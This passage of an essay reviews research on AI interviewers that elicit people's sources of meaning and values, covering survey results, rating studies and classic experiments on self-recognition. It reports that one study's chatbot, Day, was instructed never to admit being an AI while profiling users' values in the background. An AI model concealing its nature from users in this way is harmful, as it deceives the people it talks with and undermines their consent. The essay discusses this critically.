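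It should also collect concrete evidence, such as events, places and people, and avoid questions that lead only to generalisations. Finally, it should try to understand people roughly as they understand themselves, which Small and Calarco call cognitive empathy. To do this, the interviewer asks where a view came from and whether it fits the person's other views, until the interviewer could predict how the person would approach a related topic. This goal is close to the test of prediction, although the study judged the interviews by ratings, grades and word counts.

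The AI first asks which aspects of the person's life make it meaningful to them. It can ask up to about 30 questions about this, and then asks whether there is anything else to discuss. Next it asks the person to rate how well the interview summarises what gives them a sense of meaning, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well). It finishes with up to five questions about what the government could do to make the person's life more meaningful, and up to five about what the person could do. If two answers suggest depression, the program closes the chat and shows links to mental health services.

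### A mother's interview

Geiecke and Jaravel publish the full transcript of one interview about meaning. A woman began by writing that having children made her life meaningful. The AI asked why, and she said she felt she was contributing to future generations. When it asked for a specific moment, she replied that she was teaching them to be kind. It asked again, and she described a recent trip to the park, where her children had made a point of playing with a child who was alone.

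The AI interviewed the woman well. She gave three general answers before a specific one, and she might have stopped at the first if she had been typing into a text box. When the AI asked how she teaches her children such things, she said she tells them about being alone as a child and how good it felt when other children made an effort to include her.

A skilled human interviewer would probably have asked about that childhood, the most likely origin of her view. The AI had instructions to find out where people's views come from, but it asked how her children respond to the stories, and the conversation moved on to her sensitive youngest son and the death of a pet fish.

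Later she described her job at a detox centre, where heart-to-heart talks with a pregnant client had taught her not to judge the people she treats. The AI asked where else in her life she strives to apply this "non-judgmental approach". She said she does so everywhere, and described being kind to a curt waitress who turned out to have had a death in the family. Being non-judgmental was her own idea, but the AI had invited her to extend it from her clients to the rest of her life, which seems to conflict with the rule against suggesting even a broad theme.

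She gave the interview the top mark. It contains the material for a precise statement, perhaps "I notice who has been left out, and I bring them in", which would fit both the park and her own childhood. But nobody wrote such a statement or asked her about one, so she never quite articulated her source of meaning.

### From transcripts to percentages

To summarise the interviews, Geiecke and Jaravel read many of the transcripts and had a language model look for themes in them. They listed 12 activities, such as creative pursuits, and 12 subjective states, such as a feeling of belonging. A language model then read each transcript separately, judged whether the person had mentioned each activity as a major source of meaning, and justified each judgment in a sentence.

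Two research assistants coded 38 of the transcripts by hand. Their codes for the activities correlated at 0.75 with each other and at 0.63 on average with the model's. The model's agreement with the assistants is good enough for counting themes across a population but not for telling one person what her sources of meaning are.

The table gives the percentage of people who mentioned each activity, for everyone interviewed and for those who voted for Trump or Biden in 2020.

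| Activity | Everyone | Trump voters | Biden voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 72 | 82 | 70 |
| Raising children | 33 | 40 | 32 |
| Work | 31 | 35 | 29 |
| Time with friends | 30 | 21 | 35 |
| Creative pursuits | 20 | 11 | 28 |
| Religion and spirituality | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Pets | 17 | 14 | 19 |
| Learning | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Nature | 14 | 7 | 18 |
| Exercise and health | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Travel | 8 | 11 | 8 |
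| Volunteering | 6 | 4 | 7 |

People mentioned pets as often as religion and spirituality. Geiecke and Jaravel point out that a researcher writing a questionnaire might not have thought to include pets. Schnell's 26 sources do not include pets, so someone using her cards would have to choose "care" or "unison with nature" and then explain that they meant a pet.

The tie shouldn't be taken too literally. Each figure represents about 36 people, so the share among all Americans could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 22%. The percentages also count how many people mentioned a source of meaning, which is weak evidence of how important it is to them. For example, a woman who first named God may add her cat when the AI asks whether anything else makes her life meaningful.

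Among people under 35, 5% mentioned religion or spirituality and 40% mentioned friends, compared with 25% and about 20% of those over 55. Women mentioned pets more than twice as often as men did (23% against 10%). Some of the study's gaps are probably due to chance, since it compares 24 categories by politics, age, gender and income, and each group is small. But most people would expect the threefold difference between Trump and Biden voters on religion.

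The comparison by income may be the most revealing. Of people earning less than $30,000 a year, 2% mentioned travel and 26% mentioned pets, compared with 19% and 5% of those earning more than $100,000. People with little money may care less about seeing the world, or they may never have had the chance to find out whether they would enjoy it. Asking which aspects of a person's life make it meaningful leaves out whatever the person has lost or could never afford. For example, Irene, who can no longer cook for her family, might not think to mention cooking.

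Among the subjective states, 79% of people described a sense of connection or belonging, 57% described supporting or helping others, and only 11% mentioned feeling appreciated. Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that giving matters more to people than being valued. That may be right, but people may also be more willing to say they love helping because it is more flattering than saying they love being thanked.

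The coding also discards much of what the follow-up questions elicited. The AI got the mother well past the kind of answer that Schnell considers superficial, but the table records only that she mentioned raising children and work. Schnell's young man with his family celebrations would be indistinguishable from Irene in the table.

### Interviews against text boxes

The people who answered in text boxes got the same opening question, with a request to spend about 15 minutes on it, then one question about the government and one about themselves. They wrote 190 words on average, compared with 460 for the people in the interviews.

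Participants also rated the interviews slightly higher than their own texts. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how well each captured what gives them a sense of meaning, interviews averaged 3.58 and texts averaged 3.45. The difference is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the AI asked for the interview rating during the chat, and some people may have rated it higher out of politeness. Participants were also rating the whole conversation, and a rambling interview can describe someone very well because everything is in it somewhere.

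In a separate question, 52% of the interviewed group said they could clearly pinpoint their sources of meaning, compared with 41% of the text-box group. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, Geiecke and Jaravel can reasonably conclude that the interview made people surer. This doesn't show that people identified their sources of meaning correctly, since simply answering 20 questions about their lives may have made them feel clearer.

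Most people liked the experience. For future interviews, 43% would choose an AI, 19% a human, and 38% didn't mind. Several said they could be honest because they didn't feel judged, though one compared the interview to an interrogation. Another wrote that the questions "helped me come up with meaningful answers", which could mean that they helped her remember what she cares about or just think of something to say.

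Geiecke and Jaravel also asked two sociology PhD students at Harvard to compare interviews with text-box answers. Each student judged 20 pairs, matched by length rank so that long interviews were compared with long texts. The students thought the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person in 75% of the judgments and found no difference in 22.5%. In the one remaining judgment, the student preferred the text, which was the longest in the sample.

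That exception suggests that length influenced the judgments, perhaps rightly. A reader who knows about the park and the lonely childhood understands the mother better than one who has read only "having children". But the students could judge only how much an account told them, because they had no way to know whether it was true.

Other graders rated the AI's interviewing on topics that included careers and climate change as well as meaning. In the first round, 20 typed AI interviews averaged 2.95, where 3 stood for an average human expert and 5 for the best. In the second, eight sociology PhD students graded interviews by humans and by AI without being told which was which. Compared with what an expert could have done by text chat, the AI averaged 3.9 when speaking and 3.2 when typing, while human interviewers, who were PhD students or recent graduates, averaged 3.6 face to face and 2.8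 when typing. Compared with what an expert could have done in person, the face-to-face human interviewers averaged 3.6 and the speaking AI averaged 3.4.

Each average is based on only 15 to 17 grades, so the middle rankings could easily change. The AI was clearly not much worse than trained people, and AI models have had two years to improve since GPT-4o. But a grade for technique is again no evidence that the interviewee described herself correctly. In their slides, Geiecke and Jaravel call the lack of "ground truth" the key challenge in assessing such interviews.

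### Whether more words mean a truer account

The text-box group got no follow-up questions, so the comparison can't show that the extra words came from the cleverness of the AI's questions. A program that replied "Can you tell me more?" to every answer might have done nearly as well.

Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, compared fixed and tailored follow-up questions in chatbot interviews with 399 employees of a large technology company. The interviews were about how AI systems should behave, including how important it is that they are fair. For one group, the chatbot followed every first answer with the same two requests, to elaborate and to give an example. For the other groups, a language model wrote follow-up questions based on each person's answers, and one of these groups also got a summary at the end to confirm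 or contest.

People were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewers, but they didn't write significantly more for them or give them richer answers. Two researchers measured richness in 39 of the conversations by checking, among other things, whether people gave the reason behind a belief and whether they supported it with a concrete example. People seldom revealed specific motives or told personal stories with any of the three chatbots.

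This result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of depth, but it may not fully apply to interviews about meaning. Thirty-nine conversations are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Most people also have more to say about their children than about whether software is fair. The fixed questions were good ones too, since they asked for an example, which is half of what Geiecke and Jaravel's AI does. Other evidence is also mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites one study in which GPT-4 drew out less depth than follow-up questions prepared in advance, and two that suggest AI follow-ups improve answers.

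A randomised comparison from October 2026 shows more directly where the extra words come from. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had 41 university students chat by text with either a trained human interviewer or an AI about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI ran on a model small enough for the researchers to host themselves. The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and the students knew which kind they were talking to.

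| Average per interview | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Students wrote 65% more for the AI because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. It took three seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took 39. Individual answers to the AI were, if anything, shorter, but the differences in length and specificity were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a human advantage in specificity of up to about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, which would be large enough to matter.

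Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues offer several explanations, including that it is less awkward to refuse a machine and that the AI's constant probing became repetitive. Either could affect an interview about meaning, because people who feel free to skip are under less pressure to invent an answer, and people who are tired of the questions may give up before they reach an interesting one.

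Longer accounts therefore mainly reflect more questions. More questions can make an account fuller. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, 31% of the people interviewed named work as a source of meaning, against 22% of those given text boxes, and some in the second group had probably stopped writing before they got to it. Other people can also check particulars, such as whether the mother's children played with the lonely child. But each added question can also lead the person being interviewed, as the one about the mother's non-judgmental approach did. Her account grew longer and more consistent at that point, but it may also have become less accurate.

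### Predicting investments

One AI interview study compared what people said with what they did later. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) interviewed 395 Americans about why they didn't invest in the stock market. The interviews lasted about half an hour, and people wrote around 40 words per answer. Participants gave interconnected reasons, such as lack of money, fear of risk, distrust of markets, and the belief that they didn't know enough. Geiecke and Jaravel report that the content of the interviews predicted people's choices in a follow-up survey eight months later.

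This is better evidence than any rating because it shows that the answers were reflected in what people did. It may not carry over to meaning, partly because investing is a single act that a person has either done or not done. No similar act would show that the mother's children give her life meaning, because she'll be looking after them in eight months either way.

Predictions about investing can also succeed without any insight into what people value. A man who says he has no money to spare will probably still have none in eight months, so he won't own shares. And a true statement about meaning can fail to predict what a person will do. If Irene had said she loves cooking for her family, a researcher who came back after her chemotherapy would have found that she wasn't cooking.

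A fair test would need choices that are open to the person and that depend on the details of what she said. Suppose the mother's school asks her either to welcome new families or to keep the accounts for the summer fair. Someone who has read about the park and her childhood would expect her to welcome the families, but someone who knows only that she values her children and her job could not predict her choice. If readers of the full interviews predicted such choices better than readers of text-box answers, the extra 270 words would have been useful.

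### What the question brings out

Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviewer doesn't suggest answers, but the wording of its first question influences the kind of answer people give. It asks which "aspects" of their lives are meaningful, so people name parts of their lives, such as children or a job. The follow-up questions then explore whichever part they named first.

*American Life Histories* (Lagakos, Michalopoulos and Voth, 2025) analyzes more than 1,400 life narratives of older Americans that a team of writers collected in the 1930s. Human readers and language models read the narratives to identify turning points, sources of meaning and how satisfied people were with their lives. Under certain conditions, the models' answers to complex questions were indistinguishable from the human readers'.

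The sources of meaning were more varied than earlier research had suggested. Family and close relationships mattered, but so did work and contributions to the community. Women were more likely than men to cite painful family events, such as the death of a parent. Someone might well omit a death when listing what makes her life meaningful, but would find it hard to omit when telling her life story.

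In the 2024 interviews, by contrast, family was by far the most common source of meaning, and only 6% of people mentioned volunteering or community service. Too much else differs between the two sets of accounts to attribute this difference to the question. The earlier narrators were old, had lived through the Depression, and belonged to a generation with different habits of work and worship. The writers chose what to record. Readers also have to infer what gave the narrators meaning, and the narrators are no longer alive to correct them. For example, a man may have talked about the railway for an hour because it took up 40 years of his life, even if he didn't think those years were well spent.

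AI interviewers can also ask for life stories. *GuideLLM* (2025) describes one that follows an interview designed by the psychologist Dan McAdams. It asks people to imagine their life as a book and name the chapters, then to describe scenes from it, including a high point, a low point, a turning point and a childhood memory. It also asks for a religious, spiritual or mystical experience. This question would surely raise the share of people who mention religion above 17%, much as Schuman and Presser's list raised the share who chose thinking for oneself.

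What the AI learns about Walt could depend heavily on which question it asks. If it asked which aspects of his life make it meaningful, he would probably say fishing, and after half an hour it would know a lot about the beach at dawn. The language model would record "nature". If it asked for a childhood memory, he might describe his father with the newspaper, looking up when the pencil stopped. That could easily lead him to the boy next door and the hook. Neither interview would have suggested answers to him, and he might give both of them a 4.

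An interviewer can also leave the subject out of the first question. In *Rethinking the Stock Market Participation Puzzle*, Duraj, Grunow and colleagues (2025) interviewed Germans about money without mentioning investing at the start, so that people's beliefs about it could come up unprompted. An interviewer interested in meaning could similarly ask about last week, or about the hardest decision of the past year, and bring up the word "meaning" only at the end. The drawback is that people may spend the whole interview on something unrelated, such as their boiler.

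Researchers could measure the effect of the question fairly cheaply. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis et al., 2026) presents a free platform that can ask the main questions exactly as written and randomly assign people to different versions of an interview. Half could be asked the direct question and half could be asked for their life story. If work and community came up much more often in the life stories, the wording would be responsible, since the 1930s could not explain the difference. The same person could also do both interviews, a few weeks apart. If Walt ended up talking about the boy next door both when he started from fishing and when he started from his father's newspaper, that would be much better evidence than one long answer.

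## Working out a person's values from everyday chat

An interviewer who worries about steering people's answers can avoid mentioning values and infer them from the conversation afterwards. Yun, Su and Wang tried this in *AI and My Values* (January 2026). Twenty people texted a chatbot called Day about their daily lives, and an AI drew up a portrait of each person's values from the messages. Each person then spent about 90 minutes judging their portrait.

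Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It was instructed to behave like the participant's best friend, to have opinions and get bored, and never to admit to being an AI. Participants had to chat with it at least eight times, for at least five minutes each time, but on average they chatted for over three hours in total. They sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days, though one person finished in a week and another took more than seven weeks. They talked about rodeos, video games, their doctorates and what to have for dinner.

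Day wasn't told to find out anyone's values, but before each session another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read what the person had written so far and gave Day a plan for the conversation. In one version of this step, Gemini had to consider the person's core motivations, fears and values, and suggest what to explore more deeply. Suppose Gemini guessed early on that Dan cares about craftsmanship. Day would then ask about his bread, and his answers would fill the transcript with evidence for that guess.

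### Schwartz's questionnaire

Yun, Su and Wang needed something to compare the portraits with, so participants also filled in the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It measures values in Schwartz's sense, but divides them into 19 instead of his original ten types. It has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One describes a woman for whom being wealthy is important (men get a version about a man). Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

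| Area | Values with their own score | What matters to the person in one description |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thought, action | making her own decisions about her life |
| Stimulation | stimulation | having all sorts of new experiences |
| Hedonism | hedonism | enjoying life's pleasures |
| Achievement | achievement | being very successful |
| Power | dominance, resources | being the one who tells others what to do |
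| Face | face | never being humiliated |
| Security | personal, societal | living in a secure and stable country |
| Tradition | tradition | following the customs of her family or religion |
| Conformity | rules, interpersonal | obeying all the laws |
| Humility | humility | being satisfied with what she has |
| Benevolence | care, dependability | helping the people dear to her |
| Universalism | concern, nature, tolerance | protecting the weak and vulnerable |

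Some people give high marks to almost everything, so the researchers subtract each person's average over all 57 items from their score for each value. Suppose Ruth and Dan both average 4 on the three items about money, but Ruth averages 5 overall and Dan averages 3. Ruth's corrected score for money is −1, which means money matters less to her than most things do, while Dan's is +1, which means it matters more to him.

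This correction assumes that giving high marks is only a habit. If Ruth really does care about more things than Dan does, the correction removes that difference too. The scores are also as general as the value words on a card, so even an AI that predicted all of Ruth's answers correctly would not have put her honesty into words.

### A map of topics

Participants first saw a map of their own conversations. An AI had read the chats a few messages at a time, picked out topics, and sorted them into people, lifestyle, leisure, work, education or culture. Participants could click on a topic to read the AI's reasoning and the messages behind it. The maps contained 2,207 topics in all, including cheap chicken recipes and someone's habit of barking with their boyfriend.

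Participants gave the map an average of 3.95 out of 5 for accurately representing their values, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. This rating is hard to interpret because the map mostly shows what people talked about. A person could recognise every topic on it even if it missed why those topics mattered to her.

### Four answers to the same question

In the next, much more demanding test, the AI answered five questions as if it were the participant. Everyone got one question about wealth and the duties of the wealthy, and another about whether a thriving society depends more on close communities or on individual freedom. Participants had supplied the other three, which they would use to decide whether to befriend someone. One woman would ask what love means to that person.

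For each question, participants saw four unlabelled answers in random order and rated how much each was like them, from 1 to 6. The AI had written one using the person's chats, one using only their 19 questionnaire scores, one using random scores, and one in which it tried to be the opposite of the person in the chats. The table gives the average ratings. The overall figure converts them to a percentage, where 0% means everyone gave a 1 and 100% means everyone gave a 6.

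| The answer came from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| the person's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| the opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

Participants could clearly tell these answers apart, which is more than the values card trial established. But the opposite persona's answer is easy to reject, sometimes for its style alone. In the set of answers that Yun, Su and Wang publish, the opposite persona discusses community formally ("I would posit that..."), while the persona from the chats starts with "Hmm, that's a tough one". They acknowledge that the ratings mix what an answer says with how it sounds. Some participants said they believed a statement but would never have put it that way.

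Familiar details could also show people that an answer was written about them. One woman found that an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights, but the AI could know these details and still be wrong about her values.

The best evidence that values made a difference comes from the answers that contained nothing from the chats. The AI wrote both the questionnaire answers and the random answers from a list of scores, but only the questionnaire answers used the participant's own scores. People rated these about a point higher than the random ones. Neither set contained familiar anecdotes, so people were presumably responding to the values.

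Even this comparison is probably too easy, because random scores don't describe a real person. They could easily combine a love of domination with indifference to one's family, which few people would recognise in themselves. A real stranger's scores would make a harder test. Dan and Ruth both care about their friends, so Ruth might be happy with an answer written from Dan's questionnaire. Yun, Su and Wang already had 19 strangers' questionnaires for every participant, so they could have included an answer based on a stranger's scores without recruiting anyone.

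The ratings also don't show that chats are better than questionnaires. Chats did only slightly better overall, questionnaires did better on wealth, and only 20 people took part. Several participants were surprised by how much the AI could do with 19 numbers, though some found the results vague.

Agreeing with an answer is also easier than producing it. A few people gave high marks to both an answer and its opposite, and one explained that the two weren't contradictory. He may be right, since a person can want both close communities and freedom. But a rating of 6 then doesn't show that he would have given that answer himself. Participants had answered their own three questions before the interview, so independent judges could have compared those answers with the AI's without asking the participants whether they liked what they read.

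### Real and reversed profiles

Using only the chats, the AI also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire as it thought each participant would. The researchers drew a chart of its answers, with a spoke for each value, and another of the participant's own answers. They also made a reversed version of each chart by changing the sign of every corrected score, so Ruth's −1 for money would become +1.

Participants compared these charts in pairs without knowing where they came from. They chose between their own profile and its reverse, between the AI's profile and its reverse, and finally between their own profile and the AI's. The results section reports only the final choice, in which 15 of the 20 preferred their own. Unfortunately, it omits the choice between the AI's profile and its reverse, which would have shown whether people could recognise themselves in the AI's profile.

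Most people, unsurprisingly, preferred a summary of what they had already said about themselves, but five chose the AI's chart. One of them realised she had misread some of the questions. Another, a Korean woman, thought Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle and the AI had given stronger answers on her behalf. A third said the AI had done best on the questions where he had wanted to answer "it depends".

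The AI gave an item the same score as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that answered 4 to everything would be within a point whenever the person had chosen 3, 4 or 5. Across the 19 values, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. But a profile of the average person would also correlate with many individuals' profiles, because most people care more about their friends than about owning expensive things.

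Weighted kappa is a better measure because it corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, and it counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The AI did best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). It did worst on independence of thought (0.01), even though 98.4% of its ratings for that value were within two points of the participant's. Almost everyone in the study probably rated independent thinking highly, so the AI could have come close by always guessing high, without distinguishing who cared about it more.

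The questionnaire may be part of the problem. In this group, people's answers to the three items on independent thinking were barely consistent with one another (0.18, on a measure where Schnell's scales average 0.76), so no prediction could agree well with the resulting score.

The AI also tended to overstate how much people valued self-direction and to understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun, Su and Wang suspect that the model picked up this tendency in training. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Growth First, Care Second*. They found that language models consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection when responding to everyday dilemmas. A model with those priorities might well attribute them to other people.

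The conversations could have produced the same error. Only 6.3% of the topics fell under culture, the smallest share of the six categories. People in their twenties texting a friend about their week will mention many of their own decisions and few family customs, even if they spend every New Year at their grandmother's. Running the same transcripts through models with different leanings would help separate these explanations.

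### When the portrait and the person disagree

A doctoral student had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave him a 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it, though the subject had never come up. He read the explanation and accepted it, saying that it was "really true" and he just didn't think about it.

He may have discovered something about himself, but people seldom think about what they can take for granted, and someone who has always lived in a stable country may have had no reason to mention it to Day. His case looks like that of Edelman's Carla, except that he was reading a well-written paragraph, in his own voice, that described him as not caring.

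Yun, Su and Wang treat the student's response as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own. Several participants changed their minds about their answers after reading the AI's reasons. Sometimes the change was clearly for the better, as when someone had misunderstood a question. The researchers could have asked the student about his country again a month later, without showing him an explanation. If he went back to 5, he had probably chosen 2 because of the explanation.

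The AI could also be wrong about things people had discussed. It gave one man a 2 for wealth, citing a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch, while he had given himself a 5. It inferred that a woman who had joked about being embarrassed to exist cared a great deal about not being shamed by others. She gave this a 3 and said she doesn't really care what other people think of her. Feeling ashamed of oneself differs from fearing public humiliation, and a human friend might have asked which she meant.

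Other disagreements are less clearly the AI's fault. A historian had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, and the AI gave her a 2. She thought this was fair, since she cares a lot but does little about it. Raths, Harmin and Simon would have agreed with the AI, because they count something as a value only if the person acts on it. But if she feels guilty every time she reads about a dying reef, the questionnaire seems to have picked up a concern that the chats missed. The two scores measure different things, so their average would not be a useful measure of either.

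Participants saw how much Day's impression of them depended on what they happened to mention. One pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, that impression would come entirely from her job. Another compared herself to the moon, which shows only one side. The problem would be worse for Irene. If she texted Day for a month during her chemotherapy, she would write about nausea and appointments, and the AI might conclude that she values her health most.

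By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and seven thought it can have them. But they had just spent an hour and a half reading persuasive explanations of themselves, and portraits vague enough to suit everyone can also seem perceptive. Their opinions are better evidence of how convincing the portraits were than of how accurate they were. The largest change in the study was that participants became more inclined to see chatbots as helpful for understanding their own thoughts and feelings. Even an inaccurate portrait could help with this, if arguing with it helps a person work out what she thinks.

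### Values people did not mean to reveal

People who fill in a questionnaire know they are being asked about their values and can skip questions, but the participants who chatted with Day didn't have that choice. The doctoral student thought his wish to be rich had come through in his chats, though he hadn't meant to talk about it. Another participant called it "sneaky" that Day had seemed like a person while taking notes in the background.

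Seventy percent of participants didn't feel uneasy about seeing their own conversations analysed, but 85% were concerned about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. These views are consistent, because a portrait that helps Dan decide about the bakery could also help an advertiser sell him an oven he can't afford, by describing it in terms of what his hands can feel. Yun, Su and Wang use the term "weaponized empathy" for the risk that an AI could understand a person's values very well and use that knowledge against the person's interests.

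Errors carry a different risk. If an employer bought the profile of the man with the kebab, it might conclude that he would accept a low salary, and he would have no chance to explain his lunch. People would be less likely to check with him if the profile looked reliable.

The chats also reveal things about people who never agreed to take part. One participant discussed her mother's politics, and another discussed his roommate's habits. If Ruth told Day about looking after Irene, a company could end up with a fairly detailed account of how Irene feels about hospitals, faith and dying. Ruth's consent doesn't cover this information about Irene, who might not know that Day exists.

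Yun, Su and Wang want people to be able to see what a system has inferred about them, limit it and withdraw it. They also suggest that the AI should give reasons for and against its conclusions, and link each conclusion to the messages behind it. This would have helped the doctoral student, who could have seen that there were no messages about his country.

### Predicting decisions after a game

Privacy was also the subject of the game in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, the October 2025 study that tested its portraits by predicting people's answers. Five women and five men, aged 21 to 66, played in two groups. They played as themselves in a story about an online scam, with a researcher as game master. At one point they meet a concierge who wants help setting up an email account, and have to decide whether to spend time on him. (He has a useful lead, but they don't know that.)

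The game brings out more than casual chat does, because players have to choose and then justify the choice to others. Players also kept diaries, could ask ChatGPT for advice, and met afterwards to compare the story with their own lives. The researchers put all this into tables and had GPT-4o use them to write a profile of each player. They told it to think like an anthropologist, describe how the person had acted in particular situations, and leave in any contradictions. One profile describes a player who knew that sharing an email address was risky, did it anyway under pressure from the group, and later blamed themself and the others.

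A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a café flyer to get a discount, or give their date of birth to a quiz about which celebrity they would be in their next life. The model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. Its accuracy was 68% without the anthropological material and instructions, and 51%, about chance, with only the tables about each player.

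This tests prediction, which the chat study did not, and 81% is a good score. But all three set-ups used the same information about the players, so the improvement came from the background material and instructions. Some of that material described the game, and ChatGPT had helped to write the new questions from the game's scenarios. The model may therefore have done better partly because the material gave it context for the questions.

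The study also lacks a comparison with simply predicting the most common answer to each question. Another question asked whether players would enter their card details on an unfamiliar website, and most people would probably refuse. If eight in ten players gave the most common answer to each question, always predicting that answer would score 80% without any information about the individual player. The researchers could calculate this score from the answers they already have. They could also use each player's profile to predict another player's answers and see how far the score falls.

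The model did worst at predicting the answers of a player with a background in law enforcement, getting only six of the ten right. This player spoke confidently about online risks and often swayed the group, but let the others decide when things became uncertain, so the game never tested the player's expertise. The player then said yes to scanning the QR code. The profile was apparently based on the player's confidence, which the other players had also taken at face value.

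The game may also have changed the players it was meant to describe. One player had never worried about using public Wi-Fi and learned during the game that it was risky. The model could have used that recent lesson to predict that the player would turn down a risky offer a few days later, but the same prediction might have failed the following summer. The researchers also relied on what players said they would do, and people who have just spent two hours discussing scams know what a careful person would say. The researchers could have learned more by observing real choices, for example by posting the café flyer outside the room and seeing who took out a phone.

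## Experiments on whether people recognise and keep their own stated views

Nearly every method described so far relies at some point on a person reading a statement about themselves and agreeing with it. Dan agreed with his counsellor's wording, and 89.1% of the people interviewed by the values card chatbot felt well represented. Psychologists have been testing how reliable this kind of agreement is since the 1940s. They have mostly used personality sketches, political opinions and small consumer choices, so their results don't apply directly to sources of meaning.

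### One sketch for 39 students

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, recalls meeting a nightclub graphologist who wanted to read his handwriting. The graphologist said his method was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded, and he tried something close to this on his introductory psychology class.

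Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading, work and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat them two places apart, so that they wouldn't see that all the sketches were identical. Each sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

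The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review, gives the average rating as 4.3. Ratings in repetitions of the experiment in the 1970s and 1980s averaged about 4.2.

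Thirty-eight of the students marked the statement about self-criticism as true, and they were probably right. But Forer objected that such a statement is true of nearly everybody, so agreement with it is not evidence for the questionnaire that supposedly produced it. He wanted evidence that the results distinguished one client from another, which is the test of discrimination.

A high rate of endorsement doesn't show an interviewer how readily people would accept a values card that doesn't fit them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a card has an even chance of fitting Ruth before anyone asks her about it, and 90% of people accept a card that fits them. If 80% also accept a card that doesn't fit, her yes raises the chance that hers fits to only 53%. If just 20% do, her yes raises it to 82%.

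Forer gave nobody a genuine sketch, so his demonstration doesn't show how much better a genuine one would have done. It does suggest that people are less likely to accept some statements by default. Only 12 of the students agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic, and only 18 that their sexual adjustment had presented problems. Many people would also reject Dan's card about telling by hand, because anyone who never makes the same thing twice could see that it wasn't theirs. Ruth's sentence about letting close friends see what is going on in her is more like the statements in the astrology book, because most people would like to think it of themselves. A value is also easier to claim than a trait, since a person can hold a value without living up to it.

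One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire behind it 4. Forer thought people judge a whole sketch less carefully than single statements. An interviewer could therefore ask people to mark each line of a card as true, false or uncertain before asking whether the card is right.

People may also accept a description of themselves because they think an AI produced it. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people judged fictitious predictions about themselves, including some that they believed came from an AI. They found favourable predictions more valid, personalised, reliable and useful. The study tested predictions rather than descriptions of values, but the same bias may affect values cards, which are nearly always favourable. The blind comparisons in the study of everyday chat are somewhat more encouraging,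 because people rejected answers based on random scores.

### Arguing for the opposite view

Forer's students accepted vague descriptions of themselves. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people would notice that a definite opinion they had given minutes earlier had been reversed.

Researchers asked 160 people in a park to mark, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some people got general moral principles, and others got current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, stronger glue there pulled the slip off and exposed reversed versions of those statements. Their marks stayed in place, so someone who had firmly agreed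 that governments should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should.

The researchers reversed two of each person's answers, then asked the person to read out and explain those two and one unchanged answer. They also restated each answer ("so you do agree that...?") to make sure people understood what they were defending. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal. Three raters who had not seen the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

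People were more likely to notice a reversal the further their answer was from the middle of the scale, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others.

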